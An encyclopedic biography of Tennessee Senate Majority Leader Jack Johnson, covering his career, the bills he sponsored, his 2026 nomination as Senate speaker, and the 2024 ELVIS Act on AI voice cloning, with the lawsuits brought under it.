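# Jack Johnson, Tennessee Senate Majority Leader and Senate sponsor of the state's AI voice-cloning law

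## From banking and party work to the Tennessee Senate

Jack Johnson is a Republican state senator from Franklin, Tennessee, just south of Nashville. He represents the 27th Senate District, and Taylor (2026), in *Tennessee Republican senators nominate Johnson as speaker in tense post-election meeting*, describes him as the current majority leader. At that meeting, on 10 November 2026, Republican senators nominated him for speaker of the Senate, an office that carries the title of lieutenant governor. Bacallao (2026) reported in *‘We hear you’* that the full chamber takes up the nomination in the new year. In 2024 Johnson carried the ELVIS Act, a state law against unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice, through the Senate.

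### How the Tennessee Senate works

Tennessee's legislature, the General Assembly, has a 99-member House and a 33-member Senate. Senators serve four-year terms, and half of them are up for election every even-numbered year. Each two-year term of the Assembly is numbered. Johnson's first was the 105th, in 2007 and 2008, and the 114th sat in 2025 and 2026.

A Tennessee senator's job is part-time. The state constitution allows 90 legislative days over two years, normally between January and May. The Senate's visitors' book for 2009–10, *Senate of the 106th General Assembly of the State of Tennessee*, lists a senator's pay as $19,009 a year plus expenses and describes a "citizens' legislature" in which most members have full-time work at home. Johnson did too, so his business and political careers overlap for years.

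Members file about 4,000 pieces of legislation in a term. Each standing committee (there were nine in 2009–10) handles the bills in its field. A small Calendar Committee then schedules bills for the floor, where a bill needs 17 votes to pass, a majority of all senators whether or not they are present.

Senators elect one of their members as speaker for two years. The speaker presides, decides who may talk and rules on procedure, but still represents a district and can vote, file bills and join a debate after handing the chair to a colleague. The power to make committee appointments matters more. Under the Senate's rules, as set out in Ballotpedia's *Commerce and Labor Committee, Tennessee State Senate*, the speaker appoints every committee and names its chair and vice-chairs, weighing members' abilities, preferences and seniority along with the balance of the parties. A senator who wants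 to chair a committee therefore needs the speaker's goodwill more than colleagues' votes.

All the Republican senators form the Republican caucus, which settles disagreements by vote, helps its members with their campaigns, nominates a candidate for speaker and elects officers. The officers include the chair, who presides over caucus meetings, and the Republican leader, who is the Senate majority leader while Republicans hold most of the seats. The leader looks after the party's bills, speaks for the party, coordinates with the House and plans how to pass or defeat bills on the floor.

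The majority leader also sits on some of the small committees that control the flow of bills. In 2009–10, the two party leaders held two of the three seats on the Calendar Committee and sat with the speaker on the committee that first considers late-filed bills. Both leaders still had Calendar seats in 2025, when The Pamphleteer's *114th Committee List* showed Johnson and the Democratic leader, Akbari, on the three-member committee.

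When the governor belongs to the same party, the majority leader in each chamber usually also introduces the administration's bills, because the governor has no seat in the legislature. WPLN News, the Nashville public radio newsroom, listed carrying the governor's legislative package among Johnson's new duties when his colleagues picked him as leader in 2018. Since then, his name on a governor's bill shows that he argued for it and had the job of finding the votes, but it is weak evidence that the idea was his.

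### Banking, an app and another bank

Johnson was born in Amarillo, Texas, on 25 July 1968. He earned a degree in education at Texas State University and moved to Nashville right after graduating in 1991. He went to work for the city's Third National Bank, which later became part of SunTrust.

The jobs after that are harder to date because his published biographies tend to give the post he held at the time and omit earlier ones. The legislature's 2009–10 visitors' book lists him as a financial adviser and senior vice president at the bank Pinnacle Financial Partners. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senator Jack Johnson*, an archived member page from the 2011–12 term, gives the same position.

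Johnson's official entry later changed to "Small Business Owner". NORML's *Politician Info*, a page kept by the group that campaigns for legal marijuana, has an undated copy of the new entry. It lists him as chair of the Commerce and Labor Committee, a post he gave up at the end of 2018, and as an ordinary member of the State and Local Government Committee, where he had been vice-chair in 2013–14. The wording therefore most likely dates from between 2015 and 2018, and he had left Pinnacle by then. The copy of his member page at VoterVoice's *Senator Jack Johnson* still used it in 2025. Neither copy names the business, but his 2021 disclosure of interests to the state included a company trading as Leipers Fork Market.

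*Senator Jack Johnson*, a guest biography on the website of the television talk show *Huckabee*, mentions two more employers. It says he was first vice president of public affairs at an internet start-up in Brentwood and "more recently" senior vice president at Studio Bank's Cool Springs office. The start-up was Takl, whose phone app matched people who needed odd jobs done with self-employed workers. The biography mentions the 27th District, which Johnson has represented only since the 2022 election, so it cannot be older than that. Ballotpedia's *Jack Johnson* also lists him at Studio Bank, citing his campaign website as of January 2023.

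Across these sources, Johnson worked at Third National from 1991, at Pinnacle by 2009 and until at least 2011, then at Takl, and then at Studio Bank by the start of 2023. Short profiles of him disagree about what he did for a living because the talk-show biography omits Pinnacle and the legislature's entries omit Takl and Studio Bank.

### "Showing up"

On a podcast in April 2026, American Potential's *Cutting Red Tape* (2026), Johnson traced his politics to the 1980 presidential election and also credited his parents and his faith. He was 12 in 1980 and, by his own description, the "nerdy kid" who made sure to watch the evening news. Ronald Reagan won the election and was president until Johnson was 20.

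Johnson got into party politics through a chance conversation. A few months after arriving in Nashville, he attended an all-day computer training course for the bank and shared some strong political opinions with the man next to him. The man knew the secretary of the local Young Republicans, and a couple of weeks later he took Johnson to a meeting. Johnson had no money to give, so he volunteered. "I'm not good at much, but I'm pretty good at showing up," he said on the podcast, and he advised listeners to begin the same way, at a school-board candidate's event or the county party's summer picnic.

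The posts Johnson went on to hold support this story, though it is a polished one that he said he tells to audiences. According to VoterVoice, he was county chairman for Bill Frist's United States Senate campaign in 2000, district chairman for Van Hilleary's run for governor in 2002, and district chairman for the re-election of George W. Bush and Dick Cheney in 2004. In 2006 he was a delegate to the Southern Republican Leadership Conference. He also belonged to a "banking coalition" supporting Marsha Blackburn, then a member of Congress and since November 2026 the governor-elect. Unglamorous organising jobs like these leave a person with many people who owe them favours. They also kept him working in the area where he would later stand for office, and the banking coalition linked his job to his politics before he became a legislator.

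### The 2006 race and a district that changed its number

Jim Bryson, the Republican who held the 23rd Senate District, ran for governor in 2006 instead of seeking another term. Johnson won the open seat on 7 November, defeating Democrat Mary Parker by 46,722 votes to 32,109, or about 59 per cent to 41. The two candidates raised almost the same amount, $365,131 for Johnson and $364,775 for Parker, according to Ballotpedia.

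After a well-funded Democrat lost to Johnson by more than 14,000 votes, her party did not run another candidate against him for twelve years. His only opponent in 2010 was a write-in candidate who drew 288 votes. In 2014 a Green candidate took 17 per cent, and in 2018 Kristen Grimm, a Democrat, got a third of the vote. He had no Republican primary opponent in any of those three years. Johnson could therefore spend his first twelve years building a career in the Senate with little worry about losing his seat.

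Johnson's Williamson County seat was renumbered from the 23rd District to the 27th when the legislature redrew the map after the 2020 census. According to the legislature's pages from 2009 to 2012, the 23rd then covered Williamson County and part of Davidson County, which is Nashville. The Tennessee Comptroller's map of the new districts lists another senator, Kerry Roberts, in the 23rd. In 2009–10, the 27th was in the west of the state and covered Carroll, Gibson and Madison counties.

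Johnson's present district covers most of Williamson County, including Franklin, Brentwood, Nolensville and Fairview, and had about 217,000 residents in 2022. Odd-numbered Senate districts vote in the same years as the governor's race, and even-numbered ones vote in presidential years. Because his former and present districts both have odd numbers, Johnson's elections stayed on the cycle that began in 2006.

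### Committees, 2007 to 2018

Johnson joined the Senate in January 2007. According to his biography, his first vote was in the election that made Ron Ramsey the first Republican speaker in 140 years. As speaker, Ramsey had the power to appoint every committee chair. In what appears to have been his first term, Johnson sat on the Government Operations and General Welfare committees, was secretary of the Transportation Committee, and served as an assistant floor leader for his party.

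The Government Operations Committee handles bills that create or renew state departments, boards and commissions. It also deals with occupational licensing and reviews the regulations that agencies write. Johnson returned to the subject of regulations on the 2026 podcast, where he promoted the Regulatory Freedom Act, a bill that would require agencies to hear from private businesses about the cost of a proposed rule and would speed up the repeal of old ones.

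According to his biography, Johnson became chairman of Government Operations "after only two years", moved a year later to chair the commerce committee, and stayed there for nine years until December 2018. The official record supports the commerce chairmanship better than the earlier one. The Tennessee Senate's book for 2009–10 already lists Johnson as chairman of Commerce, Labor and Agriculture, but it lists him as an ordinary member of Government Operations, with Bo Watson as chairman.

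The two accounts can both be right if Johnson led Government Operations at the start of 2009 and changed committees before the book went to press. The book must have been finished after the term began, because it describes Brian Kelsey as a senator for only "part of" that term and as having spent the earlier part in the House. Counting back nine years from December 2018 also gives the end of 2009. Johnson would then have led Government Operations for about a year at most, and his biography is the only source for that role.

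Every Ballotpedia listing from 2009 to 2017 shows Johnson as chairman of the Senate commerce committee, first under Ramsey and then under Randy McNally, who became speaker in 2017. In 2013 the legislature passed *Public Chapter No. 236* to update the committee names in the state code. Johnson's committee became Commerce and Labor, and references to the old commerce committee on agricultural matters now pointed to a different Senate committee.

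The committee handles much of the state's business policy, including insurance, banks and lenders, communications, corporations, monopolies and restraints of trade, occupational licensing, labour relations, consumer protection and unemployment compensation. It became more heavily Republican during Johnson's tenure as chairman. In 2009, when Republicans held 19 of the 33 Senate seats, the committee had six Republicans and three Democrats. By 2015 it had eight Republicans and one Democrat, so Johnson had little need for Democratic votes.

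For at least his first few years as committee chair, Johnson was also a senior vice president of a bank, and the committee handled banking bills. Such overlap is ordinary in a part-time legislature. The Senate's code of ethics required senators to disclose any personal interest in a proposed law that would create a conflict, and barred them from using their office for private benefit.

Johnson held other posts alongside the chairmanship. In 2009–10 he was secretary of the Republican caucus, his first caucus office above the floor-leader ranks. He also sat that term on joint committees on business taxes, prisons, workers' compensation, charitable gaming and TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme. He was vice-chair of the environment committee in 2011–12 and of the State and Local Government committee the next term, and he remained a member of the latter through 2017.

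The National Federation of Independent Business named Johnson a Guardian of Small Business in 2012. In 2014, the Tennessee Chamber of Commerce gave him its Champion of Commerce Award, and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies named him its legislator of the year. Groups usually give such awards to legislators whose votes they like, so the awards are better evidence of his standing with business lobbies than of how well he ran the committee.

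Not every bill he sponsored for an industry passed. In November 2013 he sponsored a repeal of Tennessee's "jock tax", a charge of $2,500 a game on professional hockey. The players' union lobbied the General Assembly to abolish the tax entirely. According to Ballotpedia, the interested parties disagreed among themselves and the bill never reached a vote. His own committee chairmanship gave him no direct control over the bill, because the Finance, Ways and Means Committee handles taxes. At the end of 2018 his fellow Republicans chose him as majority leader, which gave him a say over bills from every committee.

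## Majority leader since 2018 and nominee for Senate speaker

Senate Majority Leader Mark Norris of Memphis left in 2018 to become a federal judge. Republican senators met on 3 December and elected Johnson over Mike Bell of Riceville to succeed him. The Associated Press (2018) reported that they also renominated Randy McNally as speaker, unopposed, and made Ken Yager of Kingston caucus chairman. The three men held those posts for the next eight years.

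Bill Lee, who had won the governor's race a month earlier, spoke at the start of the meeting. He wanted more vocational, agricultural and technical education, and changes to sentencing and prisoner reentry. Johnson, who would now carry the bills for those plans, told reporters that day that he was getting "bits and pieces" from Lee and needed to start on the specifics. WPLN News expected the job to make Johnson a key ally of the new governor on policy. Johnson and Lee both came from Williamson County, as did U.S. Senator-elect Marsha Blackburn and Glen Casada, the presumed next speaker of the state House.

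The caucus elects its leaders every two years, and it chose Johnson in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. The vote on 19 November 2020 was unanimous, according to *Senate Majority Caucus Elects Leadership For 112th General Assembly* (2020). The vote on 15 November 2022 was also unanimous, and the Elizabethton Star's *TN Senate Majority Caucus elects leadership for 113th General Assembly* (2022) described it as giving him a third term. In 2024 the Nashville Scene also reported his re-election to "a third term", but the term he won that year, which is now ending, is his fourth. Johnson has been majority leader for all of Lee's governorship, which ends at about the same time as his current term.

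### Bills he carried as leader

Johnson has filed some of the legislature's most contested bills of the past four years, usually with House Majority Leader William Lamberth. He also sponsored the ELVIS Act in 2024.

In 2023 the two leaders filed the session's first bill, a ban on gender-transition treatment for minors. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1* (2023) lists Johnson as sponsor of the Senate version, Senate Bill 1. The law forbids healthcare providers to use treatments, including surgery and prescription drugs, to enable a minor to live as an identity "inconsistent with the minor's sex". LegiScan's *TN SB0001* (2023) lists 13 sponsors, all Republicans, and an effective date of 1 July 2023.

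Johnson argued that these procedures can amount to child abuse. During the debate, he said the bill would treat them like other attempts to "wound, injure or disable a child", according to the Knoxville television station WBIR. Opponents considered the treatment legitimate medicine and the ban discriminatory. Families of transgender teenagers sued, arguing that the law denied their children equal protection because it allowed the same drugs for other purposes.

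The case reached the Supreme Court in December 2024. In October, Johnson had told a fundraiser in Franklin that he was proud to have sponsored the legislation that would "decide this issue for the entire United States of America". In *United States v. Skrmetti*, decided in June 2025, the Court upheld the Tennessee law by six votes to three, and it remains in force. But the ruling did less than Johnson had predicted, because it allows states to pass such bans without requiring any state to have one.

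Governor Lee wanted the state to offer school vouchers to help families anywhere in Tennessee pay for private school. A first attempt failed in the 2024 session, although legislators left money for the program in the budget. Johnson and Lamberth filed a new version in November 2024, again as the first bill of the coming session. "I'm very confident we have the votes," Johnson said, while conceding that the two chambers still had differences to work out. The bill became law in 2025.

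The vouchers, officially Education Freedom Scholarships, are worth about $7,500 per student. Supporters say they give parents a choice of school that only wealthier families had before. Some rural legislators object that the money flows to richer counties, because those counties have more private schools. *Jack Johnson Elected Tennessee Senate Speaker* (2026), an unsigned Focal News article, reports that the program also divides Johnson's own county, where public schools depend heavily on county taxes. The article credits Johnson with pushing through an expansion this year. The program can now support 35,000 students.

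In April 2026 the legislature passed Johnson's Senate Bill 2223, which gives every state-certified county sheriff until 1 January 2027 to sign a 287(g) agreement. These agreements, named after a section of federal law, let local officers carry out some immigration enforcement under federal supervision. Sheriffs can choose among several forms, from checking people already in jail to joining a task force. They do not need the consent of their county's governing body, and the state may withhold money from a sheriff who refuses.

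"Illegal immigration has real consequences for public safety and the rule of law," Johnson said in Kerry Roberts' *April 24, 2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a fellow Republican senator's summary of the session. Critics of such agreements usually say that immigrants who fear deportation stop reporting crimes to the police. Johnson was also the Senate sponsor of a 2026 law on the public disclosure of immigration enforcement records, according to a State of Tennessee list of new laws. House Speaker Cameron Sexton sponsored it in the House.

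### The Regulatory Freedom Act and his view of regulation

The Regulatory Freedom Act of 2026 drew much less attention, but it best shows what Johnson thinks about regulation. Legislators often leave the details of a law to a state agency, which then writes rules that people and businesses must follow. The act changes how agencies write these rules. The idea came from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group that has promoted similar measures in other states, and Johnson thanked the group for it on the American Potential podcast in April.

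The act requires consultation with affected businesses, which the House version filed in January laid out in detail. According to BillTrack50's *TN HB1913* (2026), an agency would have to publish a new or amended rule prominently on its website and make a good-faith effort to notify the relevant trade associations at least 45 days before a public hearing. Agencies would also report each year on the combined financial effect of all the rules they had adopted.

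Johnson's Senate version also covered emergency rules, which agencies can put into force without the usual notice and hearing. According to the summary in LegiList's *SB 2199*, an agency has 45 days to file a statement of an emergency rule's financial impact, or the rule lapses. Emergency rules expected to cost more than $1 million can also expire after 180 days, at the end of the next special session, or on the 14th day of the next regular session, unless both chambers vote to adopt them.

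The bill had little trouble in the Senate. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Regulatory Freedom Act of 2026* (2026) lists Johnson first among 22 Senate sponsors, more than enough to pass it. Another sponsor, Paul Bailey, ran against Johnson for speaker a few months later. Lee signed the act on 4 June. NFIB, the small-business lobby that gave Johnson an award in 2012, called the act a priority in *Governor Lee Signs Regulatory Freedom Act into Law* (2026) and noted that Johnson is a member.

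Johnson said in April that he had heard of no opposition from Democrats and that the governor's departments had been easy to work with. Laws of this kind still face a reasonable objection. The cost of a rule falls on businesses that can measure it and have trade associations to speak for them, while the benefit may be spread thinly over customers or workers who never learn of the hearing. Extra steps also take up an agency's time, even when the rule is good.

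"I'm not anti-regulation, but I'm anti-unnecessary regulation," Johnson said on the podcast. He accepts that agencies have to write rules, since a bill that covered every detail would have to specify how to fill out a form. But he wants the private sector to give its views first, and he wants the state to consider whether it could achieve the same goal more cheaply. He worries most about businesses with 10, 20 or 30 employees, which he thinks unnecessary rules can hurt most, and he said he had owned a small business himself.

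Johnson connects this to competition among the states. He said Tennessee has the lowest state debt per person in the country, $266, and listed low taxes and light regulation among its attractions for people leaving Illinois and California.

His principle is mostly about procedure. It covers whom an agency should consult and what it should estimate, but not which regulations are necessary. It also does not describe everything he has sponsored. The treatment ban restricts what doctors may do, and the immigration bill places a requirement on sheriffs that their counties cannot refuse. Johnson's preference for limited government is clearest in business regulation, which he oversaw for years as commerce chairman.

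### The contest for speaker

McNally told the Senate in February 2026 that he would not run again, ending 47 years in the legislature. Bailey, a senator from Sparta in rural White County, was asked at the time whether he wanted to succeed McNally and said, "Well I can't say that I don't," according to News Channel 5's *Looking back at Lt. Gov. Randy McNally's nearly 50 years*. Johnson said there would be plenty of time to talk about it. By April, Ferrell Haile of Gallatin had also expressed interest. McNally told the Nashville Scene (2026) that any of the three could do the job and declined to pick one.

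In the midterm elections on 3 November, every county in Tennessee moved towards the Democrats, who gained six seats in the state House. Republicans lost no seats in the state Senate, where Johnson was up for re-election and kept his seat.

The caucus met a week later to choose between Johnson and Bailey for speaker. Page Walley of Bolivar, who nominated Bailey, argued that the Senate needed a different approach after the election. Bailey told colleagues that the Senate should protect the people's interests even when these were "inconsistent with the president's, our party's and others in power". Bacallao reported that Johnson saw the results as a "rebuke on the national party" that did not reflect on Tennessee's senators.

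Johnson conceded that the caucus had to communicate and work together better. The Nashville Banner reported that John Stevens of Huntingdon urged members at the meeting to back Johnson because of his contributions to state elections through his "Jack Pack".

Johnson narrowly won in the first round of voting. It was the first contested race for the post in a decade, according to Focal News. The caucus had 27 members after the 2024 election and lost no seats in 2026, so 14 votes would have made a majority.

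The caucus chose Dawn White of Murfreesboro, who ran unopposed, to succeed Johnson as majority leader. She had been caucus secretary after the 2020 and 2022 leadership elections. Yager, who had become caucus chairman on the day Johnson became leader, lost that post to Becky Massey of Knoxville after several ballots. *Jack Johnson Elected Senate Speaker as Republicans Shuffle Leadership* (Motycka and West, 2026) called the meeting tense, and Haile asked his colleagues to remember that "we are family".

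Johnson is still only the nominee, and McNally remains lieutenant governor until the Senate elects a successor. Some headlines already call Johnson the new lieutenant governor, including that of Hall (2026), *Tenn.'s new lieutenant governor outlines priorities for next session*, published on 20 November. The legislature convenes on 12 January 2027 (Motycka, *Parties Set House Leadership Ahead of State Legislative Session*). Republicans hold 27 of the 33 Senate seats, so Johnson would fall short of a majority only if at least 11 Republicans did not vote for him, which is very unlikely even after a close caucus vote.

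### Priorities for 2027

Johnson set out his plans in a television interview with Hall, which Focal News' *Tennessee's New Lieutenant Governor Jack Johnson Outlines Priorities* (2026) described the next day. He wants to fix the state's execution procedure and address the cost of living. He also defended leaving the choice about vaccines to parents.

Johnson has been careful not to promise much on living costs. "We're a little more limited in what we can do at the state level," he said after the caucus vote, and he spoke of "incremental improvements". Republicans have proposed cutting the state's 4 per cent grocery tax on some staples, such as milk and eggs. Democrats have pushed for several years to abolish the tax.

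Johnson, who filed the voucher bill, also suggested that vouchers might not expand again in 2027. He said some of his members had told him to "let that sit for a year or two" while the state watched demand. He probably made this concession partly because he will need the support of rural senators as speaker.

As majority leader, Johnson had the duty to carry Lee's bills. White will take over that duty for the new governor, and Johnson will appoint the committees that hear the bills. Blackburn is an old friend of Johnson's who uses the same political consultant, and his band played at her election-night party. Johnson told Hall that he did not consider a good relationship with the next governor a liability, and that they would sometimes disagree.

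## How the AI voice-cloning bill reached Johnson and became law

In 2024 Johnson sponsored the ELVIS Act in the Senate. The act rewrote a Tennessee statute that legislators had passed forty years earlier with Elvis Presley's estate in mind. That statute concerned the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control the use of their identity. It covered names, photographs and likenesses but did not mention voices.

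### The gap in the 1984 law

*Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler, 2025) traces the statute to a lawsuit over pewter statuettes of Elvis Presley that went on sale without the licence holder's permission. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that a celebrity's right of publicity ended at death. The General Assembly reversed this with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984, which made the right a kind of property that heirs could inherit.

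According to the legal scholar Rothman (2024), in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, the 1984 act barred only unauthorised uses in advertising and potentially on merchandise or in fundraising. It did not cover a new song in an imitation of somebody's voice, both because the statute left out voices and because a song is not an advertisement. Rothman thinks Tennessee's common law, the law made by judges, probably protected voices already. But it was unsettled whether that common law still applied alongside the statute, and a singer who relied on it would have had to win that point first.

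The omission mattered much more once voice cloning became easy. Cloning software uses recordings of a person to produce new speech or singing that sounds like them. In April 2023, a track called "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, drew wide attention before streaming services took it down.

### From a party to a governor's bill

Gebre Waddell runs Sound Credit, a Memphis company that catalogues who worked on which recordings. He told the Memphis Flyer that the bill began with a conversation on a lawn at a 2023 party for the 50th anniversary of hip-hop, where guests were worried about AI fakes. Waddell suggested adding AI to one state's existing right of publicity law, which might then create momentum for a federal one. He drafted some language and showed it to people he had invited to a Zoom meeting. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA),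 the record companies' trade body, soon wrote its own version. The press conference came next, he said.

This is Waddell's own account. MusicRow (2024) listed him among the bill's supporters at the launch, which is consistent with his account but does not show how much of his draft was kept. He was an officer of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, and a member of the Tennessee Entertainment Commission, so he was well placed to get the right people into a meeting. He does not explain how the proposal got from the RIAA to the governor.

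Lee announced the bill on 10 January 2024. The Tennessee Governor's Office's *Tennessee First in the Nation to Address AI Impact on Music Industry* (2024) explained that existing law did not specifically address services that clone a person's voice or image. It also put the music industry's contribution to the state at more than 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion of economic output. In the same release, Johnson called AI exciting but a challenge for singers and songwriters. He thanked Lee "for proposing this first-of-its-kind legislation" and said he looked forward to working on it with Lamberth, his counterpart in the House.

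Tennessee's bill was "first-of-its-kind" because it explicitly covered AI imitations. California and several other states already protected voices, as *All Shook Up* (Rodgers, 2025) points out.

Lamberth filed the House version, HB 2091, and Johnson filed the Senate version, SB 2096. LegiPlex's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB2096* dates the introduction of Johnson's bill to 29 January.

### Committees, amendments and votes

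On 27 February the House Commerce Committee and Johnson's former committee, Senate Commerce and Labor, both approved the bill unanimously, according to the Recording Academy. Music organisations brought artists and songwriters to the Capitol that day to lobby legislators. MusicRow's *ELVIS Act To Move Forward In Tennessee* lists the Christian singers Natalie Grant and Matt Maher, and David Hodges, a founding member of the band Evanescence, among those who testified.

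Lamberth presented the bill to the House committee. He said it would protect artists from "some robot somewhere or another stealing their art", according to the Nashville Scene. Johnson discussed the bill at a public policy session in Williamson County, where he said of AI, "Some of that is very exciting; some of it is very scary."

The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2091* (2024), as Lamberth introduced it, applied to any tool whose primary purpose was to produce "an individual's" photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The version that passed covers a tool only if its primary purpose is to produce a "particular, identifiable" person's photograph, voice or likeness and the provider knows that the person has not authorised it. Some commentary on the act still quotes the earlier wording.

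The amendments also added exemptions. The introduced bill kept only the 1984 exemption for news, public affairs and sport, and only for uses the First Amendment protects. The final version also exempted uses such as parody, criticism and films that portray real people. Rothman considers the film exemption particularly important to the movie industry, though the vote record does not show who asked for it.

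The House passed the amended bill 93 to 0 on 4 March, and the Senate passed it 30 to 0 on 7 March, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The Senate had substituted Lamberth's bill for Johnson's so that both chambers would approve the same text. The law therefore carries the House number. Johnson is listed first among its 14 Senate sponsors, who also include the Democratic leader, Raumesh Akbari, and Johnson's later rival for speaker, Paul Bailey.

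Lee signed the act on 21 March 2024 at a honky-tonk on Broadway, Nashville's street of music bars, with the country singer Luke Bryan beside him. Johnson said he was proud to have worked with Lee and the General Assembly "to modernize our laws" (Tennessee Governor's Office, *PHOTOS*, 2024). The act took effect on 1 July.

Johnson played a real but limited part. Waddell and the RIAA wrote early drafts, and the wider industry provided the witnesses and did the lobbying. Lee adopted the proposal and announced it, and Lamberth took it through the House. Johnson filed the Senate bill, spoke for it in public and led its sponsors in a chamber where nobody voted against it. Passing this bill seems to have taken little persuasion, unlike the school vouchers.

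### What the act covers

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), the enacted text, gives every individual, famous or not, a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The law defines a voice as any sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated.

The act creates liability in three situations. The advertising clause, updated from the old law, covers anyone who knowingly uses someone's identity without consent to advertise, sell or raise money. A new publishing clause covers anyone who performs, distributes or otherwise makes available to the public a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise the use, even if nothing is sold. A new tool clause covers anyone who knowingly supplies software or a service whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of a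 particular person's photograph, voice or likeness.

The person whose identity is at stake can sue, and so can a record company that has an exclusive contract with a recording artist. Heirs can sue for at least ten years after a death, and then until they have gone two years without using the person's identity commercially. Keeping a recognisable recording on sale counts as use, so the right can last as long as a singer's records are sold.

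Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity (2024) reproduces the full statute with the changes marked. A court can order the use to stop and have the offending material destroyed. A successful claimant recovers actual losses and any additional profits the defendant made from the use. The statute triples that sum if the victim is a member of the armed forces. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanour, so an offender could be prosecuted as well as sued.

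The exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". They cover news and sports coverage, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting or incidental uses. A film may portray a real person unless it is meant to create, and does create, the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. Advertisements for any of these works are exempt too.

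### An example: a cloned singer's track

A fan could use a cloning service to copy a living country singer's voice from her albums, generate a new song in that voice and upload it to a streaming site without asking her. Listeners would recognise the voice at once.

The fan is in a weak position. The publishing clause applies because the fan made the singer's voice available to the public and knew that the singer had not agreed. Giving the song away would not be a defence. Neither would labelling it "made with AI", because the clause depends on permission, not on whether the song fooled anybody. The fan's best defence would be that the song was a parody or a comment on the singer and that the First Amendment protected it. The singer or her record company could sue. If few people had heard the song, the singer might recover little money, but the court could still order the fan to take it down.

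The toolmaker's legal position depends on the tool. A website that offers a clone of this singer by name, without her consent, fits the tool clause closely. The maker of a general music generator can argue that the product's main purpose is to make songs and that users can make millions of them without imitating her. A site that offers hundreds of celebrity voices is a harder case.

The act does not define "primary purpose". The law firm Proskauer suggests that some litigants might look to what the developers advertise, while others might count only technology that exclusively and intentionally helps people break the law. The first reading would cover a site that promotes its celebrity voices, but the second would exempt almost any tool with a legitimate use. A toolmaker that also streams its users' songs might be liable under the publishing clause too, whatever its tool's primary purpose.

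### Criticism of the act's reach

Rothman supports adding voice, which she calls useful and uncontroversial, but objects to much of the rest. The publishing clause is not limited to AI or to musical performances, so on its face it could cover news reports, documentaries, films and books. She thinks the tool clause could apply to journalists and ordinary people who share recordings they made with online tools.

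The exemptions may not reassure such people much. They apply only where the First Amendment protects the speech, and there it would override the act anyway, so they add little certainty. A documentary maker who wanted to rely on one would first have to work out what the Constitution requires. Rothman expects the scope of the exemptions to remain unclear for a long time.

The definition of voice raises a similar problem. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, asked whether people might use the act against cover bands and celebrity impersonators, and noted that the act gives courts no method for deciding whether a voice is "readily identifiable". Rodgers points out that this may depend on who is listening. People around Chattanooga would recognise a local broadcaster, and people in an office a colleague, so on a plain reading the act may protect almost anyone.

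The act's supporters see that breadth as a strength. Rodgers quotes statements from its passage that it was meant for all Tennesseans, and Grant told the House committee that cloning was "a human problem that affects us all". Fowler and Fowler call the act a gold standard and want Congress to adopt many of its provisions. They argue that it stops people from imitating an artist's songs to avoid paying for the original recordings. One of them is a lawyer for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, which backed the bill, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

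Supporters can also point out that all three clauses require knowledge. Rothman accepts that this may prevent the most extreme results but warns that courts might presume knowledge in some situations.

The supporters have the stronger argument about who deserves protection, since an office worker has as much reason as a singer to object to a fake recording of their voice. But that does not resolve Rothman's objection about which uses the law should allow. The legislature could have protected everyone and still given news and art a firmer exemption.

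### Lawsuits and attempts to amend it

Johnny Cash's estate brought a prominent early case under the act that did not concern AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer* reported that the estate accused Coca-Cola of hiring a tribute singer to imitate Cash in a college football commercial, which began airing in August 2025. The estate sued in federal court in Nashville on 25 November. The case shows that the act extends beyond the problem Lee and Johnson described at its launch, since a human impersonator can also produce a "simulation" of a voice.

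Coca-Cola filed its answer on 8 May 2026. It denied liability and argued, among other defences, that the estate had no standing to sue and that the First Amendment barred its claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on those arguments yet.

On 6 November 2026, companies that control Elvis Presley's identity and music sued Suno, an AI music generator, in federal court in California. They submitted nearly 50 recorded examples and made claims under both the ELVIS Act and copyright law, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). They want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. Suno replied that it does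 not allow prompts for specific artists' names and that it screens the audio and lyrics users upload.

Suno's reply could help it under the tool clause, because a company that blocks artists' names can argue that its product's main purpose is not to copy a particular singer. The recordings may help the Presley side more under the publishing clause, which depends on what Suno made available. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, contrasts the case with a class action filed against Suno earlier in the year by the musician Jason Isbell and others. Isbell's side argues that the model itself contains artists' identities, which is harder to demonstrate than an imitation a judge can hear in a song.

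Two proposals to amend the act failed in the 114th General Assembly. One would have changed "glee club" to "choral group" in a definition, and its House version stalled in committee, according to LegiList's *HB 905*. The more significant proposal would have extended the heirs' initial period of control from 10 years to 100, even for heirs who made no use of the right, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2655*. That bill died on 24 April 2026.

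### Why Johnson took it up

The best-supported explanation for Johnson's sponsorship is his position as Senate majority leader. Lee proposed the bill, and carrying it was part of Johnson's job, as it was part of Lamberth's in the House.

The industry's campaign helps explain why the bill existed, but it is weaker evidence about Johnson's own role. The Nashville Songwriters Association thanked him, Lee and Lamberth together for introducing the bill. However, Waddell's account does not place Johnson at any of the early meetings, and nothing shows that the industry approached him before it approached the governor.

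Johnson gave the state's music economy as his reason for backing the bill. At the launch he spoke of protecting "the music industry in our state", and at the signing, of protecting musicians' voices and creative work. Sponsors usually praise a bill in the governor's press releases, so these statements do not show how much the subject mattered to him beforehand, but they do fit his long record of working on business legislation.

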